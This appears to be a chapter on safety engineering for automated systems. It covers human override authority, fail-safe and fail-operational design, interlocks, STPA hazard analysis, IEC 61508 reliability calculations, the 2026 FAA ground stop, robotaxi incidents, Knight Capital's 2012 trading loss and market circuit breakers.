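The best-known example in favour of leaving the decision to a person is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would not begin with only five missiles, he had doubts about the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

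Petrov used his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably start, which the satellite system did not have. He also had minutes to think, since a missile from the United States takes about half an hour to reach Russia. But he could only report an attack, not launch anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported one. He later admitted that he had been far from certain. People remember the night because he guessed correctly, but one correct guess is very little evidence of how often officers in his position would be right.

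Kahn and colleagues describe an opposite case. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian boats, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis air-defence system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The US Navy had trained its sailors to rely on their own judgement over the system, and under stress their judgement was wrong.

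The US Army did the opposite with its similar Patriot missile system, and its crews learned to react quickly and trust the machine. Requiring a person to confirm each shot does little good if that person always agrees. In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, which killed three people. In some of these, the system was in a mode that required human confirmation, and the operator gave it.

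### Who should decide

The case for giving a person the last word is strongest when there is time to look for evidence that the machine doesn't have. A machine applies its rules to its readings, and when the readings are false or the designers never imagined the situation, it can do something that anyone would recognise as absurd. Flight 72's computers pushed its nose down in smooth cruise, which no pilot would have done. People can also answer for their decisions, which matters when the decision is to kill somebody.

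The case for giving the machine the last word is strongest when only seconds remain, because a human override is useless if harm comes before the person can use it. The person may be unconscious, reading a newspaper, or still working out which of 20 warnings to believe. A startled person can also turn a small fault into a serious accident, as the copilots did in the fatal crash of Flight 447 and the crew did at Three Mile Island by cutting back the emergency pumps.

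One way to compare the two is to give the machine the last word where

chance that the machine acts wrongly × harm if it does < chance that the person fails to act rightly in time × harm if they do

When Auto GCAS acts wrongly, the result is usually an unwanted climb, but when a pilot fails to act, the aircraft hits the ground. Clearly, the machine should have the final say there. A mistaken nuclear launch would be so harmful that even a tiny chance of one outweighs the benefit of speed, so a person should decide. Airliner envelope limits fall between these two cases, which is probably why two competent manufacturers disagree about them.

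The probabilities in this comparison are hard to estimate in advance, as Qantas 72 showed, so it is safer to keep the machine's authority narrow. TCAS and Auto GCAS each deal with one danger for seconds and then stop, which leaves a wrong decision little time to do damage. MCAS also dealt with one danger, but it could act repeatedly.

### What an override control needs

A person who does have the last word needs a control that works.

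The override control has to be within reach of someone who may be frightened and have both hands full. Regulation 157 requires the switch that turns the system off to be visible to the driver whenever the system is active. The person also has to be strong enough to use the control. The crew of Ethiopian 302 could reach the manual trim wheel, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn it.

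The control also has to be independent of the part that failed. The stick on Flight 72 sent its signals through the same computers that had accepted the false readings. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* records that Airbus issued a bulletin eight days after the accident, giving crews a procedure for dealing with the faulty unit. On 27 December 2008 another Qantas A330 had the same fault and did not pitch down. That doesn't prove the procedure worked, because the Flight 72 aircraft had the fault in 2006 and did not pitch down then either. Still, cutting off a bad source of data is a better remedy than using the stick to counter its effects.

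Finally, the person has to know what the control will do. The two sidesticks in an A330 are not linked, so neither copilot on Flight 447 could feel what the other was doing, and for a while it was unclear who was flying. In most Boeing airliners, the two control columns move together. Regulation 157 addresses a similar confusion in cars. When the driver turns the system off, the car must indicate this and may not switch to a more limited form of automatic steering that the driver could mistake for the full system.

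These requirements can conflict. A control that is easy to reach is also easy to hit by accident, so Regulation 157 requires something like a double press and requires the car to make sure that the driver is in control of the steering. Both steps use up some of the time available for taking back control. The regulation also lets the car weaken or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. That would help a driver who wakes up and swerves towards a lorry. But if the car's sensors are wrong about the lorry, the driver, like the captain of Flight 72, will move a control and have to wait for it to take effect.

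## Fail-safe states, interlocks and automatic shutdown

A *fail-safe* system goes to a harmless condition, called its *safe state*, by itself when something breaks, even if the fault is a loss of power or signal. A train's safe state, for example, is normally a standstill. An override control matters less in a system designed this way.

### Brakes that need air to stay off

George Westinghouse's first air brake, from 1869, had a pump on the locomotive that compressed air. When the driver opened a valve, the air flowed down a pipe and pressed the brakes against the wheels. If a hose burst, the air escaped and the train had no air brakes.

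Westinghouse reversed this in 1872. Each car now carried its own tank of compressed air, and the brakes worked as follows:

1. The locomotive filled the pipe, and the pipe filled the tanks. While the pressure in the pipe stayed up, a valve on each car kept the brakes off.
2. To brake, the driver let air out of the pipe.
3. When the pressure in the pipe fell, the valve on each car let air from the tank into the brake cylinder.

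A burst hose releases air from the brake pipe, just as the driver does to apply the brakes, so the train stops. If a train breaks in two, both halves stop for the same reason.

This protection lasts only while the tanks hold air, and locomotives also have separate brakes that need air pressure to stay applied. In July 2013, a driver parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, relying on the locomotive brakes and too few hand brakes. Firefighters responding to a fire on the locomotive shut down its engine, which powered the compressor. The air leaked away, and about an hour later the train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that a device on the locomotive could have applied the brakes along the whole train when the engine stopped, but nobody had wired it to do that.

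The *dead man's control* applies the same principle to the driver, who has to keep a handle or pedal pressed for the train to run. If the driver lets go, the brakes come on. But an unconscious driver may not let go. In January 2003, the driver of a train near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs probably held the pedal in place. The train derailed on a curve at almost twice the speed limit, and he and six passengers died. Many trains now also have a vigilance device, which requires the driver to press a button at intervals, though drivers can learn to do this without thinking.

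### When there is nowhere safe to stop

An airliner in flight has no safe way to stop, so its flight controls have to be *fail-operational*, which means that they keep working after a fault.

Automatic landing systems can be *fail-passive* or *fail-operational*. After a fault, a fail-passive autopilot disconnects and leaves the aircraft steady so that the pilot can take over. In the thickest fog, the pilot can't see the runway even from a few metres above it, so the aircraft needs a fail-operational system, which can lose one channel and finish the landing with the others.

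Fail-operational design costs more because it needs more hardware. A machine that can stop whenever its computers disagree needs only two, but one that has to keep running needs a third, or two pairs that each check themselves. The fault that disables the original must also not disable the spares. On Ariane 501, both guidance units shut down after the same error, as a fail-safe design would, even though the rocket had no safe state in flight.

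Some systems need both kinds of design. In a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so the rods drop in if the power fails and end the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still produces heat, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power, so cooling has to keep running for days. Half the core at Three Mile Island melted because it wasn't cooled adequately, even though the automatic shutdown had worked.

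### Interlocks

Interlocks prevent actions when conditions make them dangerous, even if nothing has broken. A *trapped-key* interlock on a factory machine uses a single key to turn on the power and to open the guard. The key can't come out of the switch until the power is off, so nobody can open the guard while the machine is running, unless somebody has made a copy of the key.

Interlocks can break too. A microwave oven has switches that cut the power when the door opens, and another switch that checks them. If a door switch is stuck in the "closed" position, opening the door makes the checking switch short-circuit the supply and blow a fuse. The oven then won't work until somebody repairs it. AECL left hardware interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

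### Finding the unsafe actions beforehand

After an accident, everyone knows which action an interlock should have prevented. Nancy Leveson, who studied the Therac-25 accidents, developed a method for working this out in advance, called *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
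2. Draw the control structure, which includes every controller, human or machine, with its commands and the feedback it receives.
3. Take each command and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

In the pool at Brühl, the loss would be an injured guest, and the hazardous states are too much chlorine in the water and too little. The main command is "run the dosing pump". The third step gives the following table, in which the right-hand column turns each problem into a constraint that the design has to enforce:

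| The command is unsafe when | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| the controller gives it | The pump doses although the water already holds too much chlorine | A second probe cuts the pump's power above a fixed limit |
| it is missing | The pump stays off while bathers use up the chlorine, and germs multiply | If the level stays too low, the system tells staff to close the pool |
| it is mistimed | The pump doses while no water is circulating | The pump has power only while a switch detects flow |
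| it lasts too long | The pump keeps running after the water has reached the set point | A timer stops the pump after a maximum dose, whatever the probe reads |

A list of broken parts would miss the problem in the third row, because the pump, the probe and the controller could all be working exactly as specified. Many pools dose acid and chlorine through the same pipework. If the circulation stops and the dosing continues, the two chemicals can mix almost undiluted and form chlorine gas, which reaches the bathers when circulation restarts.

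The fourth step helps decide where the protection belongs. If a stuck probe causes an overdose, only a separate probe or the timer will help. If a valve has jammed open, cutting the pump's power may not stop the flow, and the pool needs a second valve that a spring closes.

Staff are also controllers, and one of the commands they can give is to close the pool. In Brühl they didn't give it because the warning e-mails never arrived. A suitable constraint would be that the dosing stops and a siren sounds if nobody acknowledges an alarm within five minutes. The system would then have reached a safe state even without the e-mails.

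### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Two older methods are still standard in many industries. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list each part, the ways it can fail, and the effects of each failure. In *fault tree analysis*, they start from an accident and work backwards to find the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Leveson and Thomas say that in the comparisons they know of, STPA found everything the older methods found and more, particularly problems with software and with parts that worked but interacted badly. Leveson often cites a trial by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, in which several teams used different methods to analyse a real nuclear plant system. By her account, the analysts had not been told about an incident that had already happened there, and only STPA found its cause. The result is impressive,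 but it concerns a single incident, and Leveson developed STPA herself.

Independent comparisons are less one-sided. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply STPA, FMEA and fault trees to three systems, including train doors and anti-lock brakes. The students found more software safety requirements with STPA but took longer. Sulaman and colleagues (2017) applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision-avoidance system for cars. Both methods found nearly all the types of hazard, but STPA found more software errors and FMEA found more component failures.

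So STPA probably doesn't find everything the other methods find, but it still looks like the better starting point for a system that depends on software. None of these studies can show how many hazards every method missed. STPA also gives no probabilities, which a designer needs to decide how reliable a cut-off has to be.

### How often the protection itself will fail

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions. A protective system typically has its own sensor, logic and final device, such as a valve or power switch. If it shares any of these with the ordinary controller, the designer has to show that a fault in the controller won't disable the protection.

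Protection of this kind sits idle for most of its life, so the question is whether it will work on the day. For systems that have to act no more than about once a year, the standard sets four *safety integrity levels*:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The dangerous faults are those that disable the protection without giving any sign. Suppose they occur at a rate of λ per hour, and technicians test the system every *T* hours. Just after a successful test, the probability that the system has failed is zero. After *t* hours it is about λ*t*, and just before the next test it is about λ*T*. The average over the whole interval is

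λT / 2

If λ = 10⁻⁶ (one such fault in a million hours, or about 114 years), a yearly test gives 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044, which is level 2, and a monthly test gives 0.00037, which is level 3. If an overdose fault occurred in the pool once every ten years, a cut-off tested yearly would fail to stop one about every 2,300 years, provided that the cause of the overdose didn't also disable the cut-off.

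More testing looks like a cheap way to gain a level, but tests have a cost that the formula leaves out. Suppose the technicians have to switch the protection off for two hours during each test while the plant keeps running. With monthly tests, it is then off for 2 hours in every 730, which adds 0.0027 and brings the total to 0.0031. The system is back at level 2. If a test takes τ hours, the total is

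λT / 2 + τ / T

This is lowest when *T* = √(2τ/λ), which in this example is 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks. Even then it is 0.002, so to reach level 3 the operator would have to stop the plant during tests or install a second channel. Two channels tested yearly would reduce it to about 0.00024 if 5 per cent of their faults have a shared cause.

The result also assumes that tests find every fault, which real tests don't. λ covers only random hardware failures. A software error doesn't develop through wear, and a test can find it only if it includes the input that triggers it. The standard therefore adds requirements for how engineers design and check the software, but the effect of these requirements on the probability of failure is much harder to estimate.

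### Watchdogs and simple backups

Software can also freeze. A *watchdog timer* is a separate counter that runs down to zero unless the program resets it periodically. If the program freezes, the counter reaches zero, and the watchdog restarts the computer or moves the machine to its safe state.

A watchdog timer detects when software stops resetting its counter, but not when the software produces a wrong answer. One part of the software can also stall while the rest keeps running, as FirstEnergy's alarm program did in 2003, and the watchdog will miss the stall if a part that is still running resets the counter.

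A designer can guard against wrong answers with the *simplex* architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple controller that engineers have thoroughly verified stands by. A third program monitors the machine's state and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

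For a factory cart approaching a wall, the simple controller only has to brake. If the cart moves at speed *v*, can brake at *a*, and the monitor checks every *Δt* seconds, it has to switch when the distance to the wall is no more than

vΔt + v² / 2a

At a top speed of 2 m/s, with braking at 1 m/s² and ten checks a second, the simple controller must take over 2.2 metres from an obstacle. Until then the complex controller can issue any command, and nobody has to prove that it is correct. Auto GCAS, the system that pulls F-16s away from the ground, works in much the same way. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight control program had a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

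For aircraft and chemical plants, the boundary is harder to calculate. Engineers look for a quantity that always falls while the simple controller is running, as a ball in a bowl settles towards the bottom. They then choose a limit for that quantity so that no state below it is dangerous. The complex controller may operate only while the quantity stays below that limit.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If the factory floor is wet and the cart can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 4 metres to stop and will hit the wall. A cautious designer will assume a wet floor, but then the monitor will interrupt the complex controller far more often than necessary when the floor is dry. Both controllers also usually depend on the same sensors. If these overstate the distance to the wall, the switch comes too late.

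### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

Sometimes people have to put a system into its safe state. On the afternoon of 13 November 2026, a few hours after Microsoft restored its e-mail service, a flood of data hit the network that connects American air traffic controllers to their radars and radios. Konkel (2026) reports in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop* that officials saw no link between the two incidents.

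According to the regulator's account in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), about 1,000 connection attempts arrived every four to five seconds and destabilised old equipment, and radar feeds and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The FAA says it halted departures across the country at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern Time, but ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026) puts the first reports of instability at 3:36 and the order at 3:54. Flights resumed at 8:15, after the longest nationwide halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

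A ground stop is a safe state only for aircraft still on the ground. About 3,500 were in the air, and for them the system had to be fail-operational. Some frequencies and radar feeds did keep working, and all of these aircraft landed safely. The stop helped them indirectly, because with no new departures, controllers had fewer aircraft to handle every minute. Other safeguards didn't depend on the network. *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles* (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, 2026) quotes John Hansman, an MIT aeronautics professor, who pointed out that pilots can talk directly to one another, onboard equipment shows them nearby aircraft, and towers can signal with beams of light.

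Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day. The FAA says the stop did not directly cause all of them, and it hasn't published a breakdown. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* says the agency acted "out of an abundance of caution". Nobody can know whether aircraft would have collided without the stop. But the decision is hard to fault, because radar and radio were working only intermittently at most of the country's centres, and officials had to decide within minutes without knowing the cause.

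The cause is still in dispute. The trouble began while L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, was installing a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and the network settled down once the company had blocked that site and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The people involved explain it differently:

- The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, blamed a "bad installation" on a faulty fibre-optic line. According to Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026), Bedford testified that the technician had trouble configuring the router and "ultimately forced it through", which set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line.
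- Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and created a "loop of data".
- L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that it has asked the manufacturer for a software change.
- The manufacturer of the new router said that it worked as the installer had configured it.

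These accounts may be compatible, since a router with unsuitable settings, next to an older model that reacts badly to them, could produce this kind of flood. Each party emphasizes someone else's part in the failure. The FAA also attributes the failure to its old network, while Duffy is asking Congress for $50 billion to replace it, but a step in the replacement triggered the failure.

If Bedford is right about the technician, there should have been an interlock at that point. The network could have blocked any router that had not completed its configuration. This would have seemed unnecessary because technicians had installed the same device at least 68 times without trouble, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026), but an attempt at this site had failed on 21 October, which was a good reason not to force the installation.

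In ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026), Duffy also calls the monitoring "inadequate" and admits that the FAA should have supervised its contractor better. A safe state that grounds flights nationwide is expensive to maintain, so finding the fault quickly matters almost as much as the decision to stop. The FAA has since disabled the broadcast function on the El Dorado routers and about 60 similar ones elsewhere.

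### A robotaxi that moved to a safer place

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so its designers have to decide what it should do when something goes wrong. The industry calls the state it should reach a *minimal risk condition*, which usually means a stable stop, preferably out of the way of traffic.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the next few seconds from the reports that Cruise commissioned. The times count from the moment the robotaxi hit her:

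- **0 seconds.** The car struck the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. Its software wrongly recorded an impact from the side.
- **0.23 seconds.** The left front wheel ran over her.
- **1.78 seconds.** The car came to a stop with the pedestrian underneath.
- **1.83 seconds.** It began to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her along.
- **Within 5 seconds.** Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car while it was still moving.
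- **5.8 seconds.** The software noticed that a wheel was slipping and began to slow the car down.
- **8.8 seconds.** The car stopped for good. It had dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

Without the wheel slip, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. It was in the right state at 1.78 seconds but left it a twentieth of a second later because its software followed a rule suited to a minor side impact. A camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software never identified them.

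Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where everyone is, and that a brief wait for the remote staff, who needed less than five seconds to connect, would have been justified. He suggests that Cruise might have built the car to get out of the way so quickly because its robotaxis had repeatedly blocked traffic and emergency crews, which had infuriated the city. This is conjecture, but plausible. If he is right, public pressure to fix unsafe stops helped to cause an accident.

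NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), from the US road safety regulator, records that Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. The company said that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. A law firm's report published by Cruise (2024) found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the accident, but nobody pointed it out in the first meetings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the accident, and the company later closed its robotaxi business.

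### Cars that stopped and stayed

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped and blocked traffic. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes them standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as American drivers should, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Cars waiting for a reply added to the traffic jams.

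All the cars relied on the same remote workers. Suppose 20 workers each need 30 seconds to deal with a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. On a normal day, with 10 requests a minute, a car hardly waits. If 60 a minute arrive, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour the next car to ask for help waits 15 minutes. Each car is being cautious by waiting for help, but together the waiting cars block the street.

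Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, and that a system that treats each car separately may struggle to decide which one has to move first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the more serious possibility of hundreds of stopped cars after an earthquake or during a fire, when ambulances need the road.

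Waymo paused the service and told the cars to pull over. It later began giving them information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks in the very conditions they were introduced for. Whether the change is an improvement overall depends on how often the remote workers used to say no, which Waymo hasn't disclosed.

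Stopping is even riskier on a freeway. A driver at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 114 metres to avoid a stationary car, compared with 27 metres at 25 mph. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active roadworks, which the department called "an imminent hazard to public safety". A car that has entered a closed lane among workers and machinery can't safely carry on, and if it stops, it may be in the way of a lorry or of traffic merging at speed. The best protection is to keep it from entering, which the ban does crudely by keeping the cars off freeways altogether. Waymo also withdrew from freeways in its other markets.

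### False trips, and why people switch protections off

Protection can also stop a machine that has nothing wrong with it, which engineers call a *false trip*. If a real emergency happens once in ten years and the protection trips falsely twice a year, 20 of every 21 trips are false. An operator who assumes that the latest trip is false will be right 95 per cent of the time. False trips can also be dangerous, because a chemical plant has to start up again afterwards, and start-up is one of its more dangerous phases.

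The number of false trips depends partly on how the channels vote. In the following table, each channel trips falsely once in ten years and has the same rate of dangerous faults as before, with a yearly test and no shared causes:

| Arrangement | False trips | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | One in 10 years | 0.0044 |
| Two channels, either can trip | One in 5 years | 0.00003 |
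| Two channels, both must agree | Very rare | 0.0088 |
| Three channels, any two must agree | Very rare | 0.00008 |

The three-channel arrangement avoids most false trips and still protects well, so it is common in plants where a shutdown is expensive. Shared causes narrow the differences between arrangements. If they account for 5 per cent of the dangerous faults, the values in the second and fourth rows both rise to between 0.0002 and 0.0003.

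When false trips are frequent, people tend to disable the protection. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Its chief electronics technician testified that the crew had set the general alarm so that it would not sound automatically, because managers did not want false alarms waking people at night. Uber had a similar reason for its one-second braking delay in Tempe.

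False trips aren't the only reason workers bypass protective devices. In a 2006 study by the German accident insurers' federation, safety specialists estimated that workers had bypassed about 37 per cent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, at least some of the time. The figure comes from people who visit factories, not from a count of machines. Their explanation is convincing. A guard that stops the machine whenever it opens also prevents a fitter from watching the tool while setting it up. The fitter still has to get the job done, and bypassing the guard saves time every day and may never lead to an accident.

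If staff bypass a protective system for one week a year while the plant is running, this adds 0.019 to its probability of failure on demand, more than four times the 0.0044 from the hardware. The bypass lowers the system from level 2 to level 1, and better electronics cannot restore it to level 2.

Managers can require a signature for every bypass, show each bypass on the control room's main display and have it expire at the end of the shift. These measures keep people from forgetting a bypass, but they don't remove the reason for it. A machine tool can instead have a separate setting-up mode that lets the fitter see the tool without a bypass. In this mode, the machine runs slowly with the guard open, and only while the fitter holds down a button.

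## Limiting how fast and how far an error can travel

A machine tool in setting-up mode is safer mainly because it is slow. It can still cut, but the fitter has time to pull a hand away. The same idea helps with errors that nobody foresaw. If people need *T* minutes to notice an error and stop it, and the machine does harm at a rate of *r* per minute, the damage comes to about

r × T

Designers can shorten *T* only so far, but they can also cap *r*, stop the machine when its total reaches a fixed limit, or release a change to only a few computers at first. For example, a cash machine's daily withdrawal limit restricts what a thief can take before the owner misses the card, even if the bank doesn't recognise the thief.

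### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. The official account of its accident is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

A Knight program called SMARS split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to the exchanges. It ran on eight servers. The fault built up over nine years:

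1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In 2012 programmers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that would start on 1 August. To switch it on, they reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
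4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed the eighth server, and Knight had no rule that a second person should check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, whose counter no longer worked, and kept sending child orders after the exchanges had filled the original ones. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million a minute.

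From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Unlike the hotel in Brühl, Knight received its warnings, and it had an hour and a half to open one. But it had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

One of the first attempted repairs made things worse. While trading continued, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders kept arriving, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

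### A limit that wasn't connected to anything

The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. Knight's main monitoring program showed positions only after the trades had happened. It gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

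The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working cut-off at $2 million would have tripped in under a second. A limit that low might also have blocked legitimate business, since the account held positions from several sources. But even a cut-off at $200 million would have tripped after about 80 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost around $14 million. The cut-off would have stopped the trading without anyone having to find the fault, which nobody could have done in 80 seconds.

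The law already required Knight to have such a control. Under the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls designed to block an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer or the firm itself over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch apparent duplicates and orders with an erroneous price or size. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that it complies with the rule.

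The rule lets each broker set its own limits, and a broker can misjudge what needs one. In its compliance review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of its trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from leftover test data. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. It later paid $12 million to settle what SEC (2013) called the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

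### The Flash Crash and market circuit breakers

A broker's cut-off contains an error at one firm, but it can't do much when thousands of traders sell at once, each for reasons that make sense individually. Exchanges use *circuit breakers* for such sell-offs. These rules halt trading automatically when prices move past a set limit. The United States introduced market-wide breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell almost 23 per cent in one day in October 1987.

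The present American limits date from a different accident, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes how an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and resold them, often to one another. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

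At 2:45:28 p.m. a circuit breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Their prices steadied when trading resumed, and then recovered. But many individual shares kept falling because buyers had withdrawn. Some traded for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The Dow was down about 9 per cent at its lowest, short of the 10 per cent fall needed to trigger the first market-wide halt.

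There is still dispute over how much of the crash the selling program caused. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same futures that day, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel. Whatever started the fall, the five-second pause is good evidence that circuit breakers work, although prices could have started to recover at that moment without it.

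Regulators responded by tightening the market-wide limits and adding limits for single stocks. Since 2013, a large company's shares can normally trade only within 5 per cent of their average price over the past five minutes. If the best available price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

Trading pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, there were nearly 1,300, many in funds that hold a basket of shares. A fund should be worth about as much as its shares, so traders who couldn't get a price for some of the shares couldn't tell what the fund was worth. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath, 2019) found that pauses on the Nasdaq exchange helped prices adjust to new information, but that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased afterwards.

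### March 2020 and January 2016

China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016. It looked similar to the American one but had tighter limits:

| | United States since 2013 | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| First limit | 7% fall: 15-minute halt | 5% move: 15-minute halt |
| Second limit | 13% fall: 15-minute halt | 7% move: closed for the day |
| Third limit | 20% fall: closed for the day | None |

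The American percentages measure the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close. After 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the market closes, only the 20 per cent limit halts trading.

The American breaker had its first real test when the coronavirus pandemic hit the markets. It tripped four times in eight trading days:

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
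| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the index never reached the second limit. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, though its members helped run the system they were judging. On three of the four days, the index ended lower than when the halt began. These declines don't necessarily mean the halts failed. A halt can give investors time to think, and they had real reasons to decide that companies were worth less and sell.

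China's version lasted four trading days. On 4 January, its first day in operation, the CSI 300 index fell 5 per cent soon after 1 p.m., triggering a halt. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7 per cent within a few minutes, and the market closed for the day. On 7 January the same thing happened before 10 a.m., and the market closed about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. It judged that the breaker had done more harm than good, although it did not consider it the main reason for the slump.

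### Does a nearby limit speed up selling?

Traders who expect a halt may sell early for fear of being trapped, which pushes the price towards the limit. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam worked out the logic in 1994, and *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and colleagues, models it in more detail. In their model, a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile near the limit and makes the market more likely to reach it.

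The circuit breaker seems to have hastened the selling during the two minutes on 7 January, but it can't have been the only reason people were selling. After the first halt, investors in Shanghai knew that another fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so they had a reason to sell before then. But the currency was also weakening, and investors expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to end that week. After the breaker was removed, Shanghai's main index still fell more than 5 per cent on 11 January and more than 6 per cent on 26 January.

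In Taiwan, where single stocks had a daily price limit of 7 per cent, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit. So the effect seems to exist, but it is less clear for panic selling, where regulators worry about it most.

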